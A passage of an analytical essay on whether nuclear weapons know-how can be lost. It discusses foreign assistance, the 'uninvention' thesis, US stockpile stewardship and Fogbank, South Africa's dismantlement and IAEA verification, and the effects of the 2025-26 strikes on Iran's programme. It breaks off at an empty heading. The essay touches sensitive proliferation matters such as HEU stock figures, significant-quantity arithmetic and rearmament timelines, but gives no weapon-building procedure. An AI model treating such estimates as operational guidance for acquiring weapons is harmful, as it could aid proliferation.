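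Kroenig and Hymans both count China as a success. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union supplied key components for its enrichment and reprocessing plants and trained its technicians, and General Nie managed the project well. The outcome alone does not show how much the Soviet help and the good management each contributed. Hymans thinks foreign help can greatly speed up a well-run project, while a badly run one makes less use of it and may even suffer from it. This is plausible and would reconcile much of Kroenig's evidence with Montgomery's, but testing it would require several well-run and several badly run programmes, both with and without help, and there have been too few.

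Suppliers also provided different kinds of help. Israel received training and access to experienced people as well as a plant. Libya received mostly equipment, along with a weapon design, and Hymans notes that inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Kroenig's model counts both cases as assistance, so it cannot show whether equipment or know-how mattered more.

If Hymans is right, more equipment will do little for a badly run programme, and a foreign supplier cannot easily provide good management. A well-run state is more likely to lack things it can buy or learn. Michael Chase, who reviewed Hymans's book, notes that the states best placed to build a bomb quickly include American allies such as South Korea and Japan, and that the United States therefore still has to convince them that they do not need one.

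## Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A state that has built nuclear weapons has the skills and organisation that the failed programmes lacked. Most people assume that it could never lose them, hence the slogan that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of prominent American defence scholars who wrote that the discovery of nuclear weapons, like that of fire, "lies behind us on the trajectory of history: it cannot be undone".

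People draw two conclusions from the slogan. Defenders of existing arsenals argue that responsible states should keep some weapons, because any disarmed government could rebuild its own, and one that cheated would have the others at its mercy. Others want abolition but think it could never be permanent, because a treaty that removed the weapons would leave the knowledge of how to make them.

If the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons survives, a disarmed state could eventually rearm, but it might not be able to do so quickly or secretly, and it might not want to. An opinion piece in Common Dreams points out that people have abandoned plenty of technologies, such as the penny-farthing bicycle and the steam car, without forgetting how to make them. But many abandoned technologies gave way to something better, as bronze did to iron. The nuclear powers have found no replacement for nuclear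 weapons, and they do not accept the article's claim that the weapons are useless.

### Schell's deterrence without weapons

The American writer Jonathan Schell accepted that the knowledge was permanent but thought it could make abolition safer. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their weapons but keep an agreed ability to rebuild them. A government considering cheating would know that its rivals could rearm and retaliate. This threat would deter it, much as existing missiles do, but a false alarm could no longer lead to the destruction of a city within the hour.

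In a crisis, each side might suspect the other of having already started to rebuild, and rush to do the same. The plants needed for rebuilding would be obvious targets. Schell's plan also depends on skills surviving at roughly the same level in every disarmed country. If the people who built the last weapons retire and nobody replaces them, their country can't carry out a threat to rebuild within weeks. If only one country keeps its engineers in practice, it has an advantage that inspectors would find hard to measure.

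### How skills could disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is less permanent than either Schell or the defenders of arsenals assume. They use "uninvention" to mean losing the skills behind a technology, so that anyone who wants it back has to reinvent it rather than copy it.

The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented begins with the claim that building one takes tacit knowledge as well as documents. The evidence is mainly the trouble Soviet and British teams had copying a known bomb, and American designers' comments about judgment. Textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, because libraries everywhere hold it. Tacit knowledge exists only in people, who keep it by practising and pass it on by working alongside newcomers. If a country stops designing and testing weapons, its experts become less skilled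 and have no real work on which to train successors.

If work on nuclear weapons stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, everyone with experience of it would be gone. A government that then wanted the bomb might still have drawings, reports and even old hardware, but its staff would have to relearn much of the work by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare them to archaeologists who have taught themselves to make flint tools. The archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill, but it is hard to tell whether they have instead invented a new one.

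MacKenzie and Spinardi offer two generations only as an illustration, and they say that recovering a lost skill is not necessarily easier than acquiring it originally. But the first five nuclear powers took only about three to nine years to build their first bombs, including the time spent making fissile material. A rich and determined state that had lost all its tacit knowledge might therefore need only a few years to rebuild.

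A delay of a few years could still be valuable. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an unstable situation. They think that in a world with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, other governments might detect an attempt to rebuild before it succeeded, especially if the state had to produce new fissile material. They therefore want governments to combine the loss of skill with tight control of material and efforts to change what states see as their interests. In their newspaper article, they call permanent disarmament ultimately a political problem.

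### American laboratories without testing

No established nuclear power has given up weapons work for two generations, but the United States ended explosive testing in 1992 and also stopped designing and building new warheads. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this might lead to an "accidental uninvention", in which the country kept its weapons but gradually lost the judgment of the people who understood them.

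An earlier pause in testing, a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years, gave some grounds for concern. Some senior staff left, and the rest relied more on computer predictions. One designer recalled that people began to believe the programs were "absolutely true". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal.

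Twenty-two leading current and former members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss the laboratory's future. One feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, and suggested that without tests the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the record of the meeting shows no dissent.

The US government decided to fund a substitute for testing. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* recounts that a laboratory director told officials the weapons could stay reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before. The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, combines inspections of ageing weapons with experiments and computer simulations. Its annual budget has grown from $4.5 billion to more than $8 billion.

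The sociologist Sims found that the laboratories had lost some skills but developed others through stockpile surveillance, the regular examination of stored weapons. Ageing weapons would plausibly require new expertise. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that during the Cold War the United States replaced its warheads with newer designs every 15 to 20 years, so earlier designers had less need to know how a weapon would behave after several decades.

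*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) draws on an anthropologist's six years at Los Alamos, where staff described themselves as "relics" and "dinosaurs". One engineer worried that younger colleagues could not carry out a test if asked, and wanted to know how to "save a dying culture". Yet the anthropologist judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody had openly challenged the arsenal's credibility. The paper attributes this partly to a strong community whose members still believed their work was vital to national security.

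The lack of open challenges is weak evidence that the skill has survived, because without tests, outsiders cannot easily distinguish good judgment from misplaced confidence. This problem worried the designers in 1993. Warnings that the skill is declining also need some caution, because they can help a laboratory get funding. Buffett, a US Air Force officer, thought the country might "plausibly forget how to make nuclear weapons", but the laboratories have since continued to train people. In a 2026 issue of its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the "deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge" that manuals and databases do not contain.

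The ability to carry out a nuclear test is easier to judge, because the US government set a deadline for it. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), the political scientist Nick Ritchie reports that President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy in 1993 to remain able to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, held exercises and kept a list of retirees they could recall. But a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

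How much the country has lost depends on the kind of test. In 2017 the Department of Energy planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test with relaxed procedures, and five years for a test to develop a new capability. Hopkins was more pessimistic and thought that even a single test would require reinventing the process.

Ritchie concludes that a disarmed state would find it very hard to keep a whole weapons industry ready to restart, which is a serious problem for Schell's plan. The comparison with the United States is inexact, because it had working weapons and little immediate need to test. A country whose security depended on rebuilding would have a much stronger reason to stay prepared. But it would have to keep paying thousands of people to practise for a task it hoped never to carry out, and the better prepared it was, the less its rivals would believe it had disarmed.

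### Fogbank

The United States also lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in its W76 warhead, carried by submarine-launched missiles. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, describes the government's attempt to make more of it.

The government had produced Fogbank in the 1980s, then stopped in the 1990s and dismantled all the facilities except a small pilot plant. In 2000 it began a programme to extend the warhead's life. By then almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, and they had kept few records of the process. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, recognised this as one of the programme's greatest risks. It planned to build a new plant by March 2005 and allow two years to relearn the process. In the meantime staff would practise in the pilot plant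 and look for an alternative material.

The new plant opened about a year late. The NNSA stopped funding work at the pilot plant in 2003 and resumed the next year. It also dropped the search for an alternative, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again "since it had done so before". In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. The NNSA launched an emergency effort but did not complete the first refurbished warhead until September 2008, a year late.

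The production problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix them, $23 million for a renewed search for an alternative, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

GAO mainly blamed management for the problems in producing Fogbank, which many people cite as proof that a country can forget how to make its own weapons. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise argues that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The NNSA later told the Center that it had solved the production problems and that the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

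Both explanations are partly right. Better management might have avoided the delay, but the NNSA's own schedule allowed two years to relearn what its predecessors had done routinely. The United States lost this knowledge in less than two decades, even though it still had its weapons laboratories and a large budget. But it is unclear how much of the missing knowledge was tacit, and some of it was probably information that staff could have written down but didn't.

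Fogbank also shows why rebuilding a particular weapon may be harder than building just any working weapon. By 2007 better computer models had given the laboratories more confidence in the alternative material, so they might not have needed the old process. But the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because it had already been through nuclear tests. A state making a simple weapon from scratch could choose materials its engineers knew how to produce.

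### What rebuilders would have in their favour

Anyone who rebuilt nuclear weapons would know from the start that they can work, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept is a large advantage. Before 1945, French, German and Soviet physicists were less confident that a bomb would work than the British and Americans were, and the German and Soviet governments would not commit comparable resources. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and it is hard to imagine the world forgetting that a bomb can work, however long the weapons had been gone.

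Some of the skills would also survive in nuclear power and conventional weapons work. A government could recruit from those industries, though it would still have to teach its recruits to combine their skills.

Modern equipment would help too. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that Iraq bought a lot of equipment and still struggled because it lacked skilled people. That reply is fair for a country like Iraq, but less so for a former nuclear power with many experienced engineers in other industries.

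The hardest objection for MacKenzie and Spinardi is that a simple weapon takes less skill to make than the refined warheads in the American stockpile, and a government that wanted to threaten a city might settle for one. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with fissile material could make a crude bomb with readily available equipment. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, in which he and his colleagues stressed that the group would need experienced specialists. Nobody is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot rule it out.

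This objection makes fissile material central again. If a disarmed state had kept its plutonium or HEU, losing its weapon-design skills might delay a crude weapon only briefly. A state that had to make new material would also need plants and people who could run them. Uninvention therefore depends at least as much on the loss of enrichment skills as on the loss of design skills, but workers at civilian enrichment plants practise enrichment every day.

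### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

For Ritchie, the useful question is how difficult and expensive it would be to rebuild nuclear weapons after disarmament, not whether disarmament can be completely irreversible. No procedure could guarantee irreversibility, because a state determined enough to rebuild would probably succeed. A 2011 study for the Swiss government by the research group VERTIC proposed a scale of how hard disarmament would be to reverse. At the lower end, a state takes its weapons apart but keeps the components and everything else. At the upper end, it gives up both the weapons and all its means of producing them.

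Ritchie would extend the scale to include limits on civilian nuclear plants, since a state with power reactors or nuclear submarines would find it easier to rearm. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments want reactors to replace fossil fuels. In exchange, they may have to accept disarmament that is easier to reverse.

Ritchie draws on studies of how societies abandon technologies and divides a weapons industry into materials, skills, institutions and meanings (the beliefs that make the work seem necessary and legitimate). The industry lasts only while people keep these four elements connected. If they merely stop production, everything else remains and they can restart fairly easily. Rebuilding becomes very hard once the elements have decayed, for instance when the plants are gone, the experts have died and the public regards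 the weapons as shameful.

All four elements began to weaken in the United States after the Cold War, although the government intended to keep a large arsenal. The table summarises Ritchie's account.

| Element | What weakened in the 1990s | How the government responded |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings | The Soviet Union, the main justification for the arsenal, collapsed | Gave the laboratories a new purpose, "stockpile stewardship" |
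| Institutions | Senior officials lost interest and nuclear careers became less attractive | Reorganised weapons research around modelling and simulation |
| Skills | Testing ended and experienced staff left | Commissioned reviews of recruitment and funded new research |
| Materials | Safety and environmental problems closed production plants | Restarted uranium processing at Oak Ridge in the late 1990s |

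Decline in one element hastened decline in the others. When officials stopped treating nuclear weapons as a priority, ambitious people had less reason to join the programme, and fewer newcomers learned from those who were leaving. Some critics called this "structural disarmament". The decline might have gone much further if the government had wanted it to, or had not acted.

The American experience also shows that a government can reverse the decline while it still has experienced people and a reason to pay them. TIME reported that the Biden administration had given Los Alamos $4.6 billion in one year, 130% more than five years earlier, to help the country resume making nuclear weapons after a break of three decades. The laboratory had a record workforce of 17,273 and was still recruiting. The break had made production slow and expensive to restart, but the laboratories had stayed open throughout,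 so restarting was much easier than rebuilding after disarmament would be.

On Ritchie's account, a country that values its nuclear weapons is unlikely to uninvent them by accident. His account also suggests that skills would fade faster in a country that had rejected the weapons, since few people would want to keep practising. Governments can encourage that loss of skills. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia dismantle missiles, turn weapons uranium into reactor fuel, and find civilian work for nuclear scientists. These programmes dealt with materials, skills and institutions together, but Russia remained a nuclear power. Ritchie notes that no established nuclear-armed state has yet disarmed, and that South Africa, which built a small arsenal and gave it up, comes closest.

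## South Africa: what dismantlement removed and what remained

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them all up. Its government destroyed the weapons and most of the program's papers, closed the plant that had made its highly enriched uranium (HEU), and broke up the workforce. But it kept the HEU, and the former staff still had the knowledge they had gained in the program.

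### A small programme with home-made uranium

South Africa mines a lot of uranium, and around 1970 its government decided to enrich some of it before selling it. No other country would supply the technology, so South African scientists developed their own method, which was expensive and inefficient, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) by Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the IAEA. Stumpf (1995), who led the dismantling, writes that the scientists began building a pilot plant in 1971 and withdrew their first highly enriched uranium (HEU) from it in January 1978.

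By mid-1977, South Africa's atomic energy agency, later called the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), had built a complete device except for its core of highly enriched uranium (HEU). It did not have enough HEU for a weapon until the second half of 1979, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). During those two years, the lack of fissile material kept South Africa from completing a weapon.

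Engineering probably became the limit after that. Armscor, the state arms company, took over in 1979. In December 1982 it finished a prototype that an aircraft could deliver, but it did not complete a model that met all its requirements until 1987. Stumpf says Armscor built weapons about as fast as the plant supplied HEU, but Kelley says Armscor was slow even though the supply was growing, and blames a serious safety defect. The IAEA's inspectors attributed most of the delay to demanding safety and security tests. By November 1989 South Africa had six devices, one of them suitable only for an underground demonstration, and parts for a seventh.

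The workforce was small. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) puts it at about 70 in the early 1980s and 230 by 1989, with about half directly involved in weapons work. These figures leave out everyone who enriched the uranium, so they understate how many people a bomb requires. Still, Stumpf put the cost of the whole programme at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million in 1995. Iraq spent more than five times as much on enrichment and got almost no weapons material. Kelley, who inspected both programmes, thinks South Africa managed its meagre resources far better.

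### Taking the weapons apart

F.W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, when the war in Angola was ending and the weapons looked more like a liability than a protection. He approved dismantling them in November. The AEC closed the pilot enrichment plant on 1 February 1990, more than three weeks before the president's written order, and soon began taking apart the section that had made HEU.

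Armscor's engineers began dismantling the weapons in July 1990. They removed the HEU, melted it down and sent it back to the AEC, which received the last of it on the night of 5 September 1991. Wynand Mouton, a retired physicist whom de Klerk had appointed as independent auditor, checked that all of it came back.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect that September. The government did not mention the weapons. Stumpf argues that it had no duty to, because the treaty only concerns what a state does after joining. The first inventory that South Africa gave inspectors did not mention a weapons programme either, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. But it listed hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which strongly suggested that there had been one.

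The engineers were less careful with everything else. They cut up, melted or blew up the most sensitive parts, but wrote only brief lists by hand for the deliverable weapons and none for the demonstration device. Kelley calls this work haphazard, since many parts went into storage. Armscor returned its uranium-casting equipment to the AEC and made its machine tools available for commercial work.

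On 17 March 1993, a year before the country's first fully democratic election, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament that the weapons had existed. South African History Online estimates that officials destroyed 12,000 documents, and notes a later explanation that the government wanted to stop any successor from reconstructing the technology.

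According to Kelley, Armscor's engineers concentrated this destruction on hardware and paid little or no attention to computers and computer programs. They also spent little time on the records of the AEC, whose physicists had produced the original design. Armscor's staff were mechanical and aerospace engineers who, in Kelley's view, did not understand the physics. Any useful papers that were overlooked were probably the ones Armscor would have found hardest to recreate.

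The IAEA's inspectors recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings. Under one of their criteria, a part counted as destroyed if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. They applied nearly the same standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for underground tests, which Armscor filled with sand and concrete in July 1993. Destruction by this standard removes the head start that old hardware would give a new programme, but does not make starting from nothing any harder.

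### Checking a programme without its papers

The inspectors relied mainly on the uranium. An enrichment plant does not create or destroy U-235, so over the plant's lifetime

U-235 in the natural uranium = U-235 in the products + U-235 in the waste + losses.

If less comes out than went in, the state may have hidden some HEU.

The inspectors' first calculations, in 1992, showed an apparent discrepancy. Stumpf explains that it was hard to resolve because the plant had left more than 270 cylinders of waste, which together contained far more U-235 than the HEU did. Nobody had measured the waste accurately because it was worth so little. Suppose, for illustration, that it held ten times as much U-235 as the HEU. A 3% error in measuring the U-235 in the waste would then equal 30% of the U-235 in the HEU.

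IAEA inspectors used the plant's operating records to check the amount of HEU South Africa had declared. Safeguards rules require a state to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", as the IAEA reported in 1992. The inspectors went through many thousands of them, including records from periods when the plant had shut down, and worked out how much HEU it could have made. In September 1993 they concluded that the declared amount was consistent with that figure.

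The inspectors also had some evidence about the weapons themselves. Armscor had kept a log of how it built each device so that outsiders could confirm the programme had existed. The inspectors compared the numbers on surviving components with these logs and the dismantling lists, and audited the transfers of HEU between Armscor and the AEC.

Some questions could not be answered from records. Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium they used in experiments, because staff thought of it as ordinary metal. A uranium audit also could not show whether an engineer had taken a drawing home.

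The IAEA later lost most of its records of this work. Kelley says the agency kept them locked away and did not share them with member states. By 2004 its staff could find almost none of the detailed files. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the next year. Kelley reconstructed much of the story from memory, so knowledge of the world's only inspection of a dismantled nuclear arsenal now depends partly on what a few people remember.

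Inspectors returned to the main sites in 2004 and saw no sign of nuclear weapons work. In 2010 the IAEA formally concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa has never published the size of its HEU stock. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004) gives an estimate of about 330 kg of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kg enriched to 80%. If "weapons-grade" means 90%, they contain about 340 kg of U-235 in total, more than 13 times the IAEA's significant quantity.

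The government openly says it still has the material. Gwede Mantashe, the minister responsible, confirmed this in 2024 but said the enrichment level was classified, according to Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). In a reply to parliament published by the People's Assembly, the government said it had neither diluted the HEU nor sent it to the United States. The IAEA monitors the store remotely around the clock, and its inspectors make unplanned visits.

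In *Staying the course*, the political scientist Joelien Pretorius (2024) argues that successive South African governments have kept the highly enriched uranium (HEU) because policymakers define irreversible disarmament narrowly, as taking fissile material out of military use and putting it under safeguards. By that definition, South Africa has already disarmed irreversibly. Pretorius thinks policymakers would give up the HEU and the right to enrich uranium only as part of a wider move towards disarmament that included the nuclear-armed states.

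The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) reports that South Africa has also often used its HEU stockpile as leverage to promote disarmament. The country has been more willing to part with uranium it did not make. In 2011 it began returning the HEU that the United States had supplied for a research reactor, starting with 6.3 kg in spent fuel.

This policy is consistent, but it leaves South Africa well short of the most irreversible disarmament on the scale Ritchie discusses. Safeguards would probably reveal a theft or diversion quickly, but they could not physically prevent one, as with Iraq's reactor fuel in 1990.

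South Africa still claims the right to enrich uranium but no longer has an enrichment plant. A second, larger plant made fuel for its nuclear power station until March 1995, when the AEC closed it because it could not compete on cost. By then the AEC was building a laser enrichment demonstration in the hall where it had once made HEU, so some of its staff could keep practising enrichment for several years after South Africa dismantled its weapons.

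### What happened to the staff

The University of Pretoria's researchers estimated that about 400 people had worked directly on the explosives and weapons since 1970. In 2004 they sent questionnaires to those they could trace, and 118 former members of the programme replied. The researchers put the margin of error at up to 13 percentage points. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Only one person on the mailing list had an address abroad, although emigrants' careers matter most for assessing proliferation risk.

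Income fell for 44% of the former staff when they left, stayed the same for 34% and rose for 22%. Among those who became unemployed, retired or started a business, it fell for 84%. Armscor at first gave redundant staff one week's pay for each year of service, the same terms as its other workers, and its successor later raised this to two weeks. Staff had served seven and a half years on average, so a typical payment was worth about two to four months' pay. Half of those who became unemployed were out of work for six months or more.

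The researchers also calculated how satisfied people were after leaving.

| How they left | Very dissatisfied |
|---|---|
| Resigned | 19% |
| Transferred within the organisation | 22% |
| Made redundant | 71% |

The study's summary gives 6% and 8% for the first two groups, but those are numbers of people, not percentages. The researchers classed people as "very dissatisfied" by multiplying scores for seven things, including lost income, months without work and whether the redundancy payment seemed fair; nobody described themselves that way. Losing a job directly worsens several of these scores, so the method partly guarantees the result. The direct answers were milder: almost half of those made redundant thought their payment unfair, but only 8.5% of all respondents said they had left with a grudge, and about half were glad that the programme had ended.

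In March 1994, 16 former employees threatened to reveal information about the programme "to the highest bidder" unless they received more than $1 million in redundancy pay. Armscor obtained a court order to silence them, and they dropped the threat. Some of them later told the researchers that it had been a bluff.

The researchers rated the risk that former staff would help another country as moderate to high, but knew of nobody from the weapons programme who had done so. Four respondents had received foreign job offers related to nuclear work or arms. Cirincione mentions reports that some South African scientists were working in the Middle East, without saying what they did there. The researchers suggested several reasons for the good record, including strict laws, a workforce chosen for its reliability, and rules that limited each person's knowledge to what the job required. Secrecy instructions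 varied a good deal, and one man said, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested." Only about a quarter of respondents thought they had specialised skills that became obsolete when the programme ended.

People who had supplied South Africa's enrichment industry helped A.Q. Khan's network. Johan Meyer, a South African, worked for the state enrichment company until 1980, then started a business that made piping for its plants. In 2004, police arrested two of his associates, Wisser, a German, and Geiges, a Swiss, who were both permanent residents of South Africa. Prosecutors charged them with trying to obtain centrifuge equipment for Libya. A state witness said that the company both men had long been associated with had imported equipment for South Africa's nuclear programme in the 1980s.

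None of the three had been on the weapons staff, so the survey would have missed them even if everyone had replied. Kelley suspects a further connection because the former weapons plant was making a component suitable for centrifuges in 1993, but offers no proof that any reached Khan. Khan's customers mainly needed a way to make HEU, so a government that monitors only its bomb designers may miss the people who could help such buyers.

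The United States took the risk from unemployed weapons scientists much more seriously in the former Soviet Union, where about 125,000 people had worked in the weapons enterprises of ten closed cities, than in South Africa. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) describes how American programmes paid for civilian research and jobs, and the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992, offered weapons scientists peaceful work. The scientists would keep their knowledge, so these programmes aimed to remove the temptation to sell it, though it is hard to tell how well they worked. South Africa gave its redundant staff only modest payments and a little retraining, and none of them is known to have sold a weapon secret. This suggests that hardship alone leads few scientists to sell secrets, but a workforce of a few hundred is too small to show that the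 programmes in the former Soviet Union were unnecessary.

### How quickly South Africa could rebuild

South Africa's weapons, its pilot enrichment plant and the organisation in which its physicists and engineers worked together no longer exist. The staff's skills have faded more gradually. More than a third of the former staff moved to jobs in which they used little or nothing they had learned in the programme. They left at an average age of 37, and someone who was 37 in 1991 would be 72 now. Retired staff could still advise a new team, but soon few of them will be left.

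South Africa could probably use its HEU to rebuild a simple weapon within a few years. The IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days does not apply because it depends on preparations that South Africa no longer has in place. US intelligence thought Iran would need about a year for weaponisation, though Iran's specialists had worked on the problem more recently. South Africa's first team took about three years from the government's approval in 1974 to complete a device without its core. A new team would have better computers and know that the first had succeeded.

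Without the HEU, a new programme would also need an enrichment plant. South Africa's first plant took seven years from the start of construction to produce HEU. A modern centrifuge plant might be quicker, but Union Carbide's analysts thought in 1964 that even an industrial country would need at least five years to make HEU with centrifuges. Diluting the HEU or sending it abroad could therefore delay any attempt to rearm by several years, probably longer than destroying whatever papers and equipment South Africa still has.

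## Iran: what bombing plants and killing scientists removed

South Africa dismantled its own programme, whereas Iran has lost much of its programme to foreign attacks. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three facilities on 22 June. The two countries began a second campaign on 28 February 2026 and were still at war with Iran in early October. The attackers destroyed plants, may have buried much of Iran's enriched uranium, and killed scientists. Iran's remaining capabilities give some idea of how much each loss matters.

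Iran insists that its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). When the bombing began in 2025, the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, 2026). But Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which no other non-nuclear-armed member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done.

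### Damage to the plants

The June 2025 strikes destroyed one of Iran's three operating enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). The table shows the sites hit that month alongside the new damage the IAEA had listed by 4 June 2026.

| Site | What the June 2025 strikes hit | New damage in the 2026 campaign |
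|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Two enrichment plants | Entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant, and some non-nuclear buildings |
| Fordow | One enrichment plant | None listed |
| Isfahan | Four plants that converted uranium or made fuel | None listed |

The agency had no inspectors at these sites in 2026 and relied on satellite images and Iran's own notices, so it could easily have missed damage underground. The war continued after its report. But Slattery and colleagues also reported that US intelligence saw only limited new damage from the 2026 campaign.

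US agencies also thought the June 2025 strikes had added only three months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, even though the strikes wrecked every enrichment plant inspectors knew was running. That estimate makes sense if the analysts assumed that Iran could recover its 60% enriched uranium. A small plant could finish enriching it, and building the weapon would still be the longest step. The same strikes would probably have set back a state without such a stockpile by years.

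US officials also stressed the loss of a plant at Isfahan with equipment for making uranium metal. The analyst James Acton argued in a July 2025 reply, collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran's bomb*, that producing the metal "isn't particularly difficult". If so, people who know the process could replace the equipment fairly quickly.

Iran may also have plants that nobody has inspected. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

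Iran might also rebuild at a tunnel complex known as Pickaxe Mountain. In its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, written five months after the June 2025 war, the Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran could use the complex for anything from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium. Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, said in July 2026 that the complex was too deep for conventional bunker-busting bombs.

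### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said that year that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The number follows from the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

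Some of the uranium may be enriched to less than 60%, so the true figure could be a little lower. The calculation also covers only material, so it does not show that Iran could build ten weapons, or even one.

Iran had another 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5%. It could contain about 300 kg of U-235, slightly more than the 60% stock, but it needs much more enrichment to be used in weapons. Iran would struggle to do that with its main plants out of action, so the strikes reduced the value of the low enriched uranium far more than that of the 60% material.

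Most of the 60% uranium is probably at Isfahan. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in the tunnels there. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that 265 to 287 kg might lie buried at Isfahan and as much as 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). (The Israeli news site also places about 440 kg at Isfahan, but that is the IAEA's total for the whole country.)

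Iran may have moved some of this material. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* says that as the June 2025 strikes began, Iran told inspectors about unspecified "special measures" to protect equipment and material, and promised to explain them later. In February 2026, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* described regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Ynet reported in August that US intelligence agencies believed Iranian staff could still reach the uranium there through a narrow opening.

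In November 2026 Grossi said the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, according to *غروسي* (2026), an article in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

### The killing of scientists

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the leader of Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. Agahi notes that Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20% and use more advanced centrifuges. The law also required the government to reduce some IAEA monitoring unless Iran received sanctions relief.

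The killing was only one reason for the law. Iran had been expanding enrichment since 2019 in response to the US withdrawal from the nuclear agreement. But inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the killing, which targeted one man's expertise, may have helped Iran hide its equipment.

Israel killed many more scientists in June 2025, at least 14 according to reports at the time. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, argued that Iran's loss of senior scientists would set its programme back by years and badly damage its ability to rebuild. Nuclear experts replied that Iran had other scientists who could continue the work, although replacing the most experienced would take time.

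The number of scientists killed matters less than whether the survivors have the same skills. Killing fourteen could hardly stop Iran from enriching uranium, because many people there know how to do it.

Zarka's argument is more plausible for weaponisation, because fewer people know how to do it. American weapon designers say their training took five to ten years. A simple first bomb would require less skill than their refined weapons, but Iran might still find a small group of veterans hard to replace.

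The US estimate rose by only three months after a campaign that destroyed plants and killed scientists, which is some evidence against a delay of years. The estimate could be wrong, especially if the analysts did not know which skills Iran had lost.

### Help from a foreign weapons scientist

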